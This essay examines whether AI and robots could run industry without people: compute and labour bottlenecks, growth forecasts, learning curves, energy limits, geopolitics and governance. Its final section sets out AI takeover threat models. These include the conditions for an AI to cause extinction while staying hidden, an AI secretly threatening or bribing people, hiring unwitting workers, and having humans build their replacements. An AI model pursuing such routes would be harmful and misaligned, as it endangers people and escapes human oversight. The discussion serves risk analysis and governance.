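A part that makes up a small share of costs can still stop production if it runs short, so the number of chips needed is a better guide to whether they will limit growth. Binder's AI server has eight chips and replaces about 130 workers, so replacing all of the roughly 160 million American workers would take about 10 million chips. Chipmakers already sell millions of AI chips a year. But the estimate of how much computing a worker's job needs could be 100 times too high or too low. If it is 100 times too low, replacing those workers would take about a billion chips.

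Some shortages have already started. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), reports that the boom in data centres has raised the price of memory chips. Better software would let the same chips control more robots, and some of a robot's electronics can use older kinds of chip that are easier to make. A chip shortage therefore looks more likely to delay growth by several years than to end it, unless controlling robots takes far more computing than Binder assumes.

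### If people must still do one task in twenty

Binder expects that a few hard-to-automate tasks would limit growth less than it might seem, because workers freed from other tasks could move to them. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of labour.

Economists who study "weak links", the scarce steps that hold back everything else, often expect much smaller gains. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones points out that people have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but aren't 100 million times as productive. However fast computers calculate, somebody still has to decide what to calculate.

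Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, turn this idea into a model. The important number is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how well more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is 0, the economy needs tasks in fixed proportions, as a bicycle needs two wheels and one frame. If σ is 1 or more, unlimited amounts of one task are enough to make output unlimited. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. If machines became infinitely good at tasks that make up a share s of the economy, and nothing else changed, output would be multiplied by:

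(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of the American economy, so doing all of it infinitely well would raise output by less than 1%. Doing the same for all cognitive work, about a third of the economy, would raise output by less than a fifth. These estimates depend heavily on the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how easily more of one kind of work can make up for less of another. If σ were 0.75, doing all cognitive work infinitely well would more than triple output.

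This formula assumes that workers whose tasks are automated no longer contribute to production. Jones and Tonetti's appendix has a version in which those workers move to the remaining tasks. The table shows the results of both versions for an economy where people start by doing all 20 tasks equally well, and machines then do unlimited amounts of 19 of them.

| Output as a multiple of the starting level | Fixed proportions (σ = 0) | Jones and Tonetti's value (σ = 0.3) |
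|---|---|---|
| Freed workers stay out of production | 1 | 3.6 |
| Freed workers move to the last task | 20 | 72 |

Binder's 20-fold figure assumes fixed proportions and workers who can move between jobs. Jones and Tonetti's own model produces an even larger gain if workers can move as freely. The result therefore depends heavily on whether freed workers could do the remaining jobs. Many office workers could probably learn to pull cables through a building, especially with AI guidance, but very few could learn to polish the mirrors in a lithography machine.

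Binder's figure holds only if people keep one in 20 of the tasks they still do, rather than one in 20 of all tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines already did 81% of tasks in 2023, so 5% of all tasks would be about a quarter of what people do now. If people kept that quarter, and output required tasks in fixed proportions, today's workers could support only about four times as much output.

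Some weak links would hardly affect industry. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that may need people for decades include calming a patient with dementia at night, teaching kindergarten, playing professional sport and rewiring a renovated building. Only the rewiring closely resembles work needed to produce machines. If training enough electricians takes several years, that will delay growth. If nobody can automate the work or train more people to do it, production will eventually stop growing.

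A scarce input can also stop limiting growth. *Explosive growth from substitution* describes a study of the Industrial Revolution, when population and capital grew quickly but land rents stayed almost flat. Coal and steam power had probably made the economy much less dependent on land. Something similar could happen if engineers redesigned machines so that the scarce skill was no longer needed. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) notes that Jones and Tonetti's model can't represent this properly, because it assumes that new ideas improve all tasks at once, whereas real companies would concentrate on the bottlenecks.

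### Why most economists forecast slow growth

The best-known low estimate comes from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu. In his 2024 paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, he estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, by at most 0.66% over ten years. He multiplied the share of tasks that AI affects by the average saving on each. According to Inc. Russia, he expected that AI would become able to do simple office and cognitive tasks that make up about 20% of American work, and that companies would automate a quarter of those within a decade. That is 5% of all work, so the 0.66% gain implies an average saving of about 13% per task.

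The result depends on those inputs. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares Acemoglu's paper with one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel that uses the same formula. According to Jones and Tonetti, Acemoglu's figure works out at less than 0.1 percentage points a year and Aghion and Bunel's at 0.7.

Acemoglu has kept roughly to his forecast, which Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, reports as a productivity gain from AI of about 0.55% over the next decade. In a later essay, Acemoglu accepted that the models had improved faster than he expected, but still forecast that AI would automate 5% of work and add about 1.5% to GDP in ten years. According to Business Today's *‘AI won’t take your job anytime soon’*, he called the figure "no more than a guesstimate" and said manufacturing and construction could take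 longer to automate than office work.

Acemoglu told Lichtenberg that really large gains would need something close to AGI, which he doubts is near. His estimate is a forecast for a decade without AGI, so it doesn't contradict Binder's calculation.

In Jones and Tonetti's model of full automation, growth depends mostly on how soon automation happens. If it continues much as it has in the past, growth reaches only about 2.5% a year by 2075. If every industry's machines improve as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and modeled income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. The first scenario is a weak guide to the effects of AGI because it assumes the historical pace of automation. That pace is itself uncertain, since Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT estimate which tasks machines had taken over in each period. In *Weak links and limits to economic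 growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects automation to come earlier than Jones allows for, and therefore expects growth of at least 30% by 2040.

Other economists accept rapid progress in AI but expect slow growth for a while. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) call growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and consider 4% to 5% a more reasonable baseline. Recent data fit a slow start. In an analysis done mostly in June 2026, Carollo and colleagues found that most firms used AI lightly or not at all, and that its effect on national productivity still seemed small.

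Another objection is that earlier transformative technologies didn't cause explosive growth, as one participant points out in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about AI and growth. But none of those technologies could replace workers in general. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) say a main reason this time could be different is that an AI workforce can itself expand.

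Part of the disagreement is also about what to measure. Economists usually forecast GDP, which weights goods by their prices, while Binder counts physical output. If machine-made goods are 20% of spending, doubling their quantity in a year adds about 20 percentage points to GDP growth. If they become so cheap that they are only 2% of spending, the next doubling adds about 2 points. Factories could therefore multiply for years while GDP grew much more slowly, because people would spend most of their money on things machines couldn't provide.

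### Who would buy it all?

Factories can't keep expanding without enough demand for what they make, and few people would want a new car every other day. Automation could also reduce demand by taking away the wages that most people live on.

People have enough unmet needs to absorb the first few doublings of physical output. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's output, or between three and four doublings. But people without wages could buy these goods only if they owned part of the machine economy or received money from someone who did. Consumer demand could therefore run out long before people's needs were met.

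Investment can replace consumer demand for a time, because much of what a growing economy makes is machinery for other factories. But investors expect those factories to eventually lead to sales to consumers, so they would cut back if they thought consumers would soon have enough.

Rivalry between states could sustain growth even after consumers had enough, because it has no similar natural limit. Governments ordered the tanks and aircraft of the Second World War, and a government might keep building factories simply because its rival did, though this would be a wasteful reason to grow.

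### Permits, strikes and export controls

Even very useful technologies can take decades to spread. Inc. Russia repeats Acemoglu's example of electricity: New York and London got central power stations in 1881, but only half of factories and homes used electricity in the 1920s. Binder replies that slow adoption would at worst delay the explosion, and that generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did. He also expects companies to take on AI workers much as they take on skilled people, without rebuilding everything around a new machine. That seems right for software, but robots need parts, space and maintenance, so they will probably spread more slowly.

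How much a rule slows growth depends on how often companies have to comply with it. If a regulator takes two years to certify a robot design and the maker can then produce millions of copies, growth starts two years late. If every new mine, factory and power line needs its own two-year permit, the wait slows every doubling, just as construction time does. Governments could limit these repeated delays by approving standard factory designs or setting aside industrial zones.

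Liability could hold back robots that work near people. Insurers have little basis for setting a price until robots have built up an accident record, and a new model may need a new record. Factories that keep people out avoid much of this problem, so liability would probably delay robots in homes and hospitals more than robots that make other robots.

Workers could resist too. If an automated port still needed a few electricians or crane operators, they could stop the whole port by striking, so their bargaining power might grow as their numbers fell. Workers might also refuse to share the unwritten know-how that Cotra expects companies to train AI on.

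Export controls can cut a country off from parts it can't make. When China restricted exports of rare earths, manufacturers from Detroit to Tokyo scrambled, according to the podcast TechSurge. Governments can also restrict AI. Days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the United States temporarily put export controls on it. Binder's transition model assumes that America's existing trade continues and that American industry supplies all additional production, so it doesn't cover a case where the country needs many more Dutch lithography machines or Chinese magnets. A large country could eventually build these industries itself, but that might take years.

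Governments could also ban a fully automated economy. Binder thinks a lasting ban is unlikely, because any country that allowed full automation would soon be much richer and stronger than the rest. This is a serious argument, but a ban could still last. Some countries have given up nuclear power while others kept building reactors, although this cost them far less than giving up full automation would. And a small country that broke a ban would still need chips, machine tools and materials from abroad. The few countries that produce these could delay growth for a long time if they agreed to withhold them.

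### When growth would have to end

On Earth, the final limit is energy. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that solar power on Earth could provide about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy captures today. If energy use grew in step with output, output could double between 11 and 12 times. Those doublings would take about 18 years at Binder's growth rate for solar power with batteries, plus a few more years for the slow start. Solar power in space could provide far more energy.

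People would probably want to stop this growth earlier. Multiplying energy use by 3,000 would take roughly half of the sunlight the planet absorbs, leaving much less for forests, farms and oceans. If governments limited industry to a tenth of that energy, it could still grow 300-fold and would stop growing only about five years sooner.

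## How would better technology speed the process up further?

Better technology could shorten the doubling time of an automated economy from about a year to between four and eight months, even if engineers used only past or present production methods. New technology might shorten it to weeks. The evidence is weaker for shorter doubling times. Industrial records partly support estimates of months, but estimates of weeks rely on designs that nobody has built, and estimates of days rely mostly on comparisons with living things.

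The calculation behind yearly doubling assumes that technology doesn't improve. Binder expects this assumption to become false within a few doublings, because by then AI minds would vastly outnumber human ones and would change how factories make things.

### When each doubling is shorter than the last

If robots become twice as easy to make, the same factories can turn out twice as many in the same time, so the growth rate doubles. Learning curves give a rough idea of how soon that might happen. The usual formula, which *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) applies to reactor parts, is:

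Y = aX^b

Here Y is the average cost of a unit, X is the number made so far, a is the cost of the first unit, and b is a negative number. Each doubling of X multiplies the cost by 2^b. If b is −1/3, a doubling cuts the cost by 21% and three doublings halve it. Todd assumed almost the same rate for humanoids.

Davidson and Hadshar compare several such rates in a paper for Forethought. Halving costs takes about three doublings in the economy as a whole, two to ten in energy industries, and only a fifth of a doubling for computer chips, an exception. The investment firm ARK Invest estimates one doubling for robots but doesn't publish its data. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that the number of robots would probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubled.

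Suppose the number of robots takes a year to double the first time, and its growth rate doubles every three doublings. The second doubling then takes 9.5 months, the third 7.6 and the fourth 6. Because each doubling takes 21% less time than the last, even an infinite number of them would take only 1/(1 − 2^(−1/3)) years, or about 4.8. The number of robots can't become infinite in five years, so physical limits must end the pattern.

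One such limit is the energy available on Earth. If energy use grew in proportion to output, output could grow about 3,000-fold before reaching that limit. The table shows how short the doubling times would be by then.

| Doublings needed to double the growth rate | Time for all doublings, on paper | Doubling time at 3,000 times today's output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 3 hours |
| 3 | 4.8 years | 25 days |
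| 5 | 7.7 years | 74 days |

Davidson and Hadshar get shorter doubling times because they count humanoid robots, of which very few exist so far. They estimate that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could run 100 trillion humanoids, about a billion times as many as companies had made by 2025. Reaching that number would take 30 doublings. By then, the doubling time would have fallen to a few hours if cost halved with every three doublings, or to an absurd fraction of a second if it halved with every one.

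Steelworks and power stations can't multiply a billionfold, because the world already has so many of them. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that growth could slow if factories or infrastructure had a worse learning curve than robots. Raw materials might also have a worse curve. *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* (2019) cites a finding that their cost fell by only 5% with each doubling, although the cost may already have been close to a floor. At that rate, halving the cost takes 13 or 14 doublings, more than Earth's energy would allow.

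### Does making more really cause the savings?

The calculation assumes that costs fall because companies produce more. Costs might instead fall because researchers find better methods over time. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) found that the two explanations fit past data almost equally well, because production usually grows at a fairly steady rate.

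An industrial explosion would show whether costs fall because of growing production or the passage of time. If a motor's production doubles every three years and its cost halves every nine, either the three doublings or the nine years could explain the halving. If production started doubling every year, the cost would halve in three years if production were the cause, but would still take nine years to halve if time were.

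Wars are a better test, because governments order tanks when they need them rather than when tanks get cheap. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2022) studied production in the Second World War and found that experience and outside technical progress contributed roughly equally to falling costs. If only half the savings came from experience, halving the cost would take six doublings instead of three, and those six would take about nine years.

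But the other half wouldn't disappear, because AI would also speed up the research behind it. The effects of volume and research are also hard to separate. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) notes that high production may simply indicate a profitable product, which companies then work harder to improve. Some models measure the two effects separately, but *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) explains that researchers seldom have enough data to use them. If research matters more than volume, slow physical tests, such as gearbox wear tests, will limit the savings more.

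In the comments on Forethought's essay, Davidson suggested that a superintelligent AI could also learn ten times as much from each robot as people do. Doubling times might then fall to a month at 10 billion robots instead of 100 billion, after which costs would fall at the usual rate. One commenter expected the rate to improve too, since modern engineers can build a safe rope bridge at the first attempt, while earlier builders might have needed a thousand attempts. Davidson accepted that people's progress might level off at a point where a superintelligence would keep improving.

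### How industry would speed up AI

More factories would also lead to better AI, which could then improve the factories. Forethought divides progress in AI into three feedback loops, in which AI can write better AI software, design better chips, or direct robots that build more chips. The estimates in the table are rough and leave out obstacles such as regulation.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance that progress keeps accelerating | Possible increase in effective computing power |
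|---|---|---|---|
| Better software | About three months to train a new model | 50% | About a trillionfold or more |
| Better chip designs | Many months to adapt factories and make the chips | 65% | About a millionfold |
| More chips | Years to build new factories | 80% | About 100,000-fold on Earth |

A loop accelerates if doubling its inputs more than doubles its output, because each doubling then comes sooner than the last. If output less than doubles, progress slows down again after the initial boost from automation. For AI software, where the input is research and the output is efficiency, Forethought estimates 1.2 doublings of output for each doubling of research, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, so progress could easily speed up or slow down. METR found that AI development at Anthropic was going about twice as fast, which shows an initial boost but doesn't show whether it will grow.

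Each doubling of research into chip design has historically produced roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar. AI would at first increase only the thinking part of that research, so the gain from AI alone would be smaller. In chip production, twice as many robots can build twice as many factories, and if the robots also improve, output more than doubles.

Because of these delays, software will probably speed up first. As Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* points out, software doesn't have to wait for manufacturing. If software progress stalls, chips could still restart it, but much more slowly.

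Physics limits the chip loops. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, known as Landauer's limit. Forethought estimates that a simple calculation erases about ten bits, which would allow 30 billion billion calculations per joule. In early 2025 chips performed about 10 trillion per joule, leaving room for a roughly three-millionfold improvement. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, could in principle go further. The limit on the number of chips comes from assuming that AI's share of electricity rises 100-fold while total energy use rises 3,000-fold.

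Working robots could also provide training data. Davidson and Hadshar assume that doubling the number of robots would roughly double researchers' opportunities to collect data and run experiments, which is probably too generous for robots doing the same job. Physical Intelligence's model depended heavily on the variety of its recordings, so it would learn less from a million robots loading tablets than from a thousand robots working in different kitchens. Adding robots doesn't speed up experiments proportionally either, since ENPIRE's eight robots solved a task only 2.5 times as fast as one. This feedback loop would be strongest if companies put robots into many kinds of work and shared the recordings, though competitors may not want to share them.

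### Factories designed for machines

Some improvements need no new technology. Engineers design today's factories on the assumption that workers are expensive and have to be present, and that companies can wait decades for a machine to pay for itself. In *The AI industrial explosion part 3 going faster*, Binder estimates how much faster an automated economy could grow if engineers dropped those assumptions.

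The safest change is to stop building things that only people need, such as offices, drivers' cabs and payroll departments. Once AI has shortened construction delays, this change raises the growth rate from 0.68 to 0.88 a year and cuts the doubling time from about 12 months to about 9.5.

Manufacturers could also build cheaper machines that wear out sooner. A press that lasts 30 years is a good investment today, but in an economy that doubled every year it would be a negligible part of the capital stock for nearly all of its life. A lighter press that lasted five years would free steel for other machines when steel was scarcest. The possible savings are uncertain because Binder used Claude's engineering estimates of how much lighter each kind of equipment could be, and no measurements support them.

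Cheap robot labour also changes the best way to make things. Binder estimates that robots and computing would replace a worker for about 8% of today's wage, so using more labour and less machinery would often make sense. Binder compares a steel mill from 1947, which employs 50 workers, with one from 2017, which employs five. The older mill needs less equipment per tonne of steel, so robots could reproduce it sooner. American industry has spent decades replacing workers with machines, and the maximum rate at which it could grow if labour were free has more than halved since 1947.

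To measure the effect, Binder let a computer choose the best method for each product from American records for 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. Only 97 of the 398 industries were similar enough to compare. If the comparison is limited to products that can be measured in physical units, such as tonnes, and what only people need is removed, the economy could grow at a rate of 1.12 a year and double in about seven months. Adding the less certain comparisons, better management and lighter equipment brings the doubling time below five months.

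Delays become more important as growth speeds up. Suppose an economy makes only machines, and each machine takes half a year to install:

| New machines per existing machine per year | Doubling time without the delay | Doubling time with the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 4 months | 7 months |
| 4 | 2 months | 5 months |

Making the machines four times as productive therefore cuts the doubling time by a little more than half. Further progress would depend on building faster as well as producing more, and some steps are hard to speed up, such as hardening concrete and curing furnace linings.

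Binder's range of four to eight months also assumes today's mix of energy sources. An economy that ran on today's solar panels couldn't grow that fast, however well engineers redesigned its factories.

### How fast could the energy supply double?

A solar panel must run for some time before it has produced enough energy to make another panel. In *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power*, Binder calculates that this takes about 1.6 years in an economy running on current solar farms. Such an economy would take more than 13 months to double, even if nothing else limited its growth.

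Much of that energy goes into making panels last for 25 years. Binder's alternative is a plastic film that weighs about 100 grams per square metre, lies on the ground and lasts for one year. Two very thin layers of perovskite, a class of crystal that absorbs light well, would turn sunlight into electricity. Batteries that rust iron and then reverse the process would store power for the night. The system would take about ten days to generate as much energy as was used to make it, including the storage and a 1,000-kilometre power line.

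Building the factories that produce all this also takes energy. An aluminium smelting cell, for instance, must run for about 16 days before the energy in its output matches the energy used to build it. After including factories and construction delays, Binder gets a doubling time of 16 days. Other versions of the design and longer transport delays give doubling times between about ten days and a month.

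Thermodynamics leaves limited room for improvement. Separating iron or aluminium from oxygen takes a minimum amount of energy, and the best plants already use only about twice that. If every material in Binder's design were made with the minimum energy, the system would take three days instead of ten to generate as much energy as was used to build it.

No one has built such a system, and some of its parts might not work well enough. The battery needs a catalyst that lasts a year, but researchers have shown it working for only hundreds of hours. Known reserves of iodine and caesium would run out after a few doublings of the world's energy supply, but other designs might avoid caesium, and seawater contains more iodine.

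Electricity supply could plausibly double in weeks, but doubling that fast is much more speculative for the rest of the economy. With today's technology, even free energy would raise Binder's estimated growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, because industries such as steel and machine tools would then limit growth. Binder thinks mining and smelting could probably keep up with the new solar power system, but is less sure about robots, vehicles and chips, which have much longer supply chains.

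Waste heat limits how large industry can grow rather than how fast. Nearly all the energy industry uses ends up as heat, so fission or fusion power would warm the planet even without releasing carbon dioxide. If such sources raised energy use to 100 times today's level, which would take fewer than seven doublings, waste heat alone would warm Earth by about a degree, before counting any effects on clouds or ice.

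### Flies, rats and smaller machines

Living things copy themselves much faster than factories do. Davidson and Hadshar point out that fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, and suggest that robots might eventually match these rates. Some bacteria double within hours, but flies and rats are more useful comparisons because they have brains and can respond to what they sense.

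Still, a fly only has to make more flies, while an industrial system has to make motors, chips, power lines and the machines that produce them. Flies also start with food that plants have already made, whereas a factory has to start with rock. Algae need little more than light, water, air and a few minerals, and the fastest double every couple of hours, but Binder notes that they can't generate electricity or carry energy over long distances. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) accepts flies as proof that physical things can double quickly but calls the analogy weak evidence about AI. Davidson first called the fly's doubling time an upper bound on speed, then agreed with a commenter that this was wrong, since engineers might beat evolution or might fail to make anything that small that could also rebuild an economy.

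Another commenter proposed using fly-sized packages of engineered cells that would multiply, then merge into large animals that could work as robots. If the packages doubled every two days, one gram could grow in 100 days into enough material for 10 billion 100-kilogram robots. Davidson replied that metamorphosis transforms a single organism rather than combining millions, and that larger, more sophisticated organisms generally take longer to reproduce.

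Shrinking ordinary machines might help too. A tool one-fifth the size has a fifth as far to move, so it can often finish a step in a fifth of the time. A self-described engineer who read Binder's third post estimated that a machine shop at one-fifth scale could double in about five weeks and later build full-size machines. But he found that ovens and electric motors don't follow this rule, and small motors are among the parts robots need most.

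### What molecular manufacturing would need

Nanotechnology would take this shrinking to its limit. Davidson and Hadshar rely partly on *Nanosystems*, a 1992 book by the engineer Eric Drexler, which analyses machines that build objects by placing molecules one at a time. Such a machine would have to hold reactive molecules in exactly the right position, join them, let go and repeat this billions of times with very few mistakes. It would also need pure raw materials, power and instructions, and would have to make all its own parts.

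Cells show that molecular machines can copy themselves, but they build from a narrow range of materials and usually work in water. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that a mechanical arm couldn't control a chemical reaction by itself, because many surrounding atoms have to guide the reaction. He argued that anything able to do this would closely resemble an enzyme. Drexler's supporters answer that Drexler never proposed the design Smalley attacked. Nobody has built a general molecular assembler that could settle the argument.

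Even a perfect assembler would need energy. Binder estimates that nanotechnology that stored power overnight and sent it across a country would still take weeks to double, because its batteries and cables would face the same physical limits. If it did all its work where it collected sunlight, it might double in several days.

We know almost nothing about how long AI would take to develop such machines. Epoch AI says hardly anyone has worked this out, and suggests that researchers specify a technology and the AI's abilities, then estimate the work required. Binder's energy study is the only public example that it knows of. Such studies can establish what is possible long before anyone can build it. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach space, 41 years before one did. But his equation didn't show how long the engineering would take, and a sound design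 for an assembler wouldn't show that either.

However, fast growth doesn't depend on assemblers. *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* argues that larger self-copying machines would have much the same practical consequences. Binder's solar film, for example, would need new materials and a lot of robot labour, but no machine that places single molecules.

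## Why does it matter whether AI could run industry without people?

Being needed gives people power. AI systems that depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs have a reason to keep them alive, and governments that depend on people for taxes and soldiers have to take some account of their interests. Industry that ran without people would weaken this power, probably long before the last job disappeared. It could also let one country produce far more goods and weapons than its rivals. But it could make goods, housing and medical care cheap for everyone.

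### AI that still needs electricians

In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, Cotra defined AI systems as "self-sufficient" when they could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely even if every person suddenly died. An AI that killed everyone before reaching that point would soon lose its power supply.

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, led a team that looked for ways AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, disease or climate change. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he concludes that an AI would need four things: the goal of causing extinction, control of the necessary physical systems, people's help in acting and staying hidden, and the ability to carry on without people. It would need the last because some people would survive the first attack, and the AI would have to keep working while society collapsed.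 A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity, for example, would leave more than 800,000 people alive.

But an AI could do enormous harm without killing everyone. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take control of the world while people still did key physical jobs. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* adds that an AI in control would not need to hurry and could have people build the machines that would replace them. In the scenario *AI 2027*, the government wants a rapid robot build-up anyway, so the AI only has to make sure it goes smoothly.

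An AI could also hire people who didn't know what they were working for. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) describes a study of a website where AI agents can pay people to do physical tasks. Programs had posted a sizeable minority of the listings. A person may have been behind any of these, and workers had no reliable way to tell. Many people applied, but few listings led to finished work, so the site is better evidence that people are willing to take such jobs than that AI can already get much done this way.

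Dependence therefore protects people only if enough of them realise that something is wrong and stop cooperating. In her debate with Lee, Cotra guessed that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI systems, and Lee agreed. An AI could hardly threaten or bribe that many in secret, but it might manage with a few thousand, so the protection would weaken gradually as the AI came to need fewer people. Dependence also wouldn't stop an AI that didn't care about its own survival, or a person who used AI to attack others.

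### What a two-year lead would be worth

Binder points out that if output doubles every year, a country with a two-year head start would produce four times as much as its rival. This assumes the two countries start out equal. If the follower began with twice as much industry, the leader would end up only twice as large. A two-year lead would also make less difference at first. In one version of Binder's transition model, energy output takes 4.3 years to double the first time, and at that pace the leader would produce only about 40% more energy.

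With steady yearly doubling, the ratio would stay at four to one. It would widen if larger economies grew faster, which Davidson considers in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He uses this formula:

Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is the time in years, and k sets how quickly growth speeds up. Suppose one country starts with an output of 2 and another with 1, and k is 0.1. After four years, the larger country produces 2/(1 − 0.8) = 10 and the smaller one 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.7, so a twofold lead has grown to sixfold. The formula could hold only for a limited time, because it gives the larger country infinite output after five years.

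Countries that trade with each other count as one economy in this calculation. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the rest of the world could outgrow it by trading among themselves. A country would need more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. Davidson thinks a lead in AI could plausibly raise the United States' share above half, and notes that America and its allies together already produce more than that.

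A single company might even do it, though he thinks this is unlikely. If it had $1 trillion of machines and factories, it would need nine doublings to overtake the roughly $400 trillion that the rest of the world owns. That would take nine months at one doubling a month, or nine years at one a year, and the slower pace would give governments plenty of time to step in.

### Could rivals copy, buy or block the technology?

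Copying is usually easier than inventing. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades, partly by adopting technology that already existed. Robot designs are especially hard to keep secret because a buyer can take a robot apart.

Rivals could also buy the technology, since companies with the best AI would want to sell it. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI might instruct German workers to build robots in German factories. Germany would then have robots that could build more. To prevent this, the American government would have to stop American companies from making very profitable sales. Davidson tentatively concludes that a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world only through a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. He doesn't know whether any country would make that effort.

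A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* objects that leaks and spying happen at human speed, so if a country were advancing 100 times faster than normal, its rivals would still learn its secrets at the usual pace. This objection is most convincing if only the leader has advanced AI. A rival whose AI was a year behind could also analyse stolen designs quickly, although it would still have to build the factories.

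Countries can block each other by withholding essential supplies. The United States restricts exports of AI chips, and China has restricted exports of rare earths. Because no country can make advanced chips alone, a sudden end to trade would hurt everyone, including the leading country. Davidson thinks a leading country might accept this harm, or separate its economy gradually, because a few weeks of slower growth might seem very minor compared with economic dominance.

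His essay leaves out military action, which may be the most dangerous response. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that a country might start a war to stop a rival from pulling too far ahead. They also point out that much larger industries could build much larger nuclear arsenals. A country's growing economic lead could therefore provoke an attack years before the lead was large enough to protect it.

If growth stopped at Earth's physical limits, the followers would eventually catch up. The leader could prevent this by claiming solar energy in space, because only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth.

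### Would authoritarian states grow faster?

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that authoritarian states might expand industry faster because they can make people consume less and are more willing to ignore environmental rules. In a podcast, Davidson and MacAskill raise the possibility that such a state could become industrially dominant even if it lost the race to AGI.

An authoritarian state could catch up with a democracy that started earlier if it reinvested more of its output. Suppose the two are initially equal and each could grow at 0.8 a year by reinvesting everything. The democracy starts two years earlier but reinvests only half its output, so it grows at 0.4 a year. If the authoritarian state reinvests everything, it would catch up two years after it starts.

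The result depends entirely on the difference in saving, which could be much smaller. Democracies have cut consumption sharply in wartime. The United States, for example, stopped making civilian cars in 1942. Dictators also spend money on things that don't help industry grow, such as secret police. And a high saving rate would be little help to a country that couldn't get chips for its robots. China's lead in humanoid robots probably has more to do with its suppliers than with its form of government.

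### Would every state become a petrostate?

Binder argues that governments have been accountable to people partly because they needed them as taxpayers and soldiers. Rulers funded by oil revenue can ignore the public, and often do, and he thinks full automation could put every government in that position. Even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom might refuse an order, but Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* warns that AI could replace them with systems loyal to a single person.

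Real oil states have turned out very differently. On average they are less democratic than other countries, but researchers disagree about how far oil is the cause, since many were autocracies before they found it. Norway was a stable democracy before its oil boom and still is. Gulf monarchies such as Saudi Arabia provide their citizens with subsidised services and public jobs but give them little say in government. Venezuela has enormous reserves, but years of misrule left much of its population poor. A government that doesn't need taxpayers can still treat people well, but whether it has to seems to depend on institutions that existed before the oil revenue.

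The comparison with oil states may understate the danger, because those states still need soldiers and large numbers of workers, many of them foreign, while a fully automated state would need neither.

Automation could worsen a government's finances even as the economy grows. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models its effect on the European Union. In the main scenario, automation raises economic output by 12%, but government deficits grow by nearly 1% of output, mostly because more income goes to capital, which is taxed less than labour. Government finances worsen further if foreigners own the new machines. A government in this position would depend less on workers and more on whoever owned the machines. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes an unlikely but severe outcome in which AGI concentrates the global economy and breaks democratic institutions.

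### What people could gain

Machines that can build drones can also build houses and hospitals. Binder estimates that within about a decade of full automation, everyone in the world could have the living standard of a wealthy American. Forethought says cheap physical labour could also reduce hunger and disease.

These gains would take time. Binder expects physical goods to become more expensive at first, because investors would compete for machinery and construction workers. Even with cheaper construction, land in crowded cities would remain scarce. Robots could soon make existing drugs and medical equipment cheaper, but new drugs would still need trials in people.

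In principle, the world could gain much of the benefit while industry still needed people. By Binder's figures, that living standard would take more than ten times today's output, and production could grow 20-fold while people still did one in 20 of their present tasks. The pressure to automate the last tasks would come mainly from competition between companies and between states.

### Proposals for tracking and governing the build-out

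The survey of the AI supply chain that Cotra wants would also count the people AI depends on. The survey would be more useful if it also recorded how much skill the remaining jobs take, because an AI could replace an uncooperative labourer more easily than an uncooperative chip engineer.

A government could try to require that people keep doing some of those jobs. By Cotra's definition, AI that can run the power grid isn't self-sufficient as long as people still run it. But she doesn't propose such a rule, and she expects the AI industry to automate itself within a couple of years of being able to. The rule would have to survive strong commercial pressure, and a country that adopted it alone might fall behind.

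To keep power from concentrating, MacAskill and Moorhouse propose spreading data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and giving many groups access to the most advanced AI. No single government could then easily cut off the rest. But wider access would also give more people the means to misuse AI.

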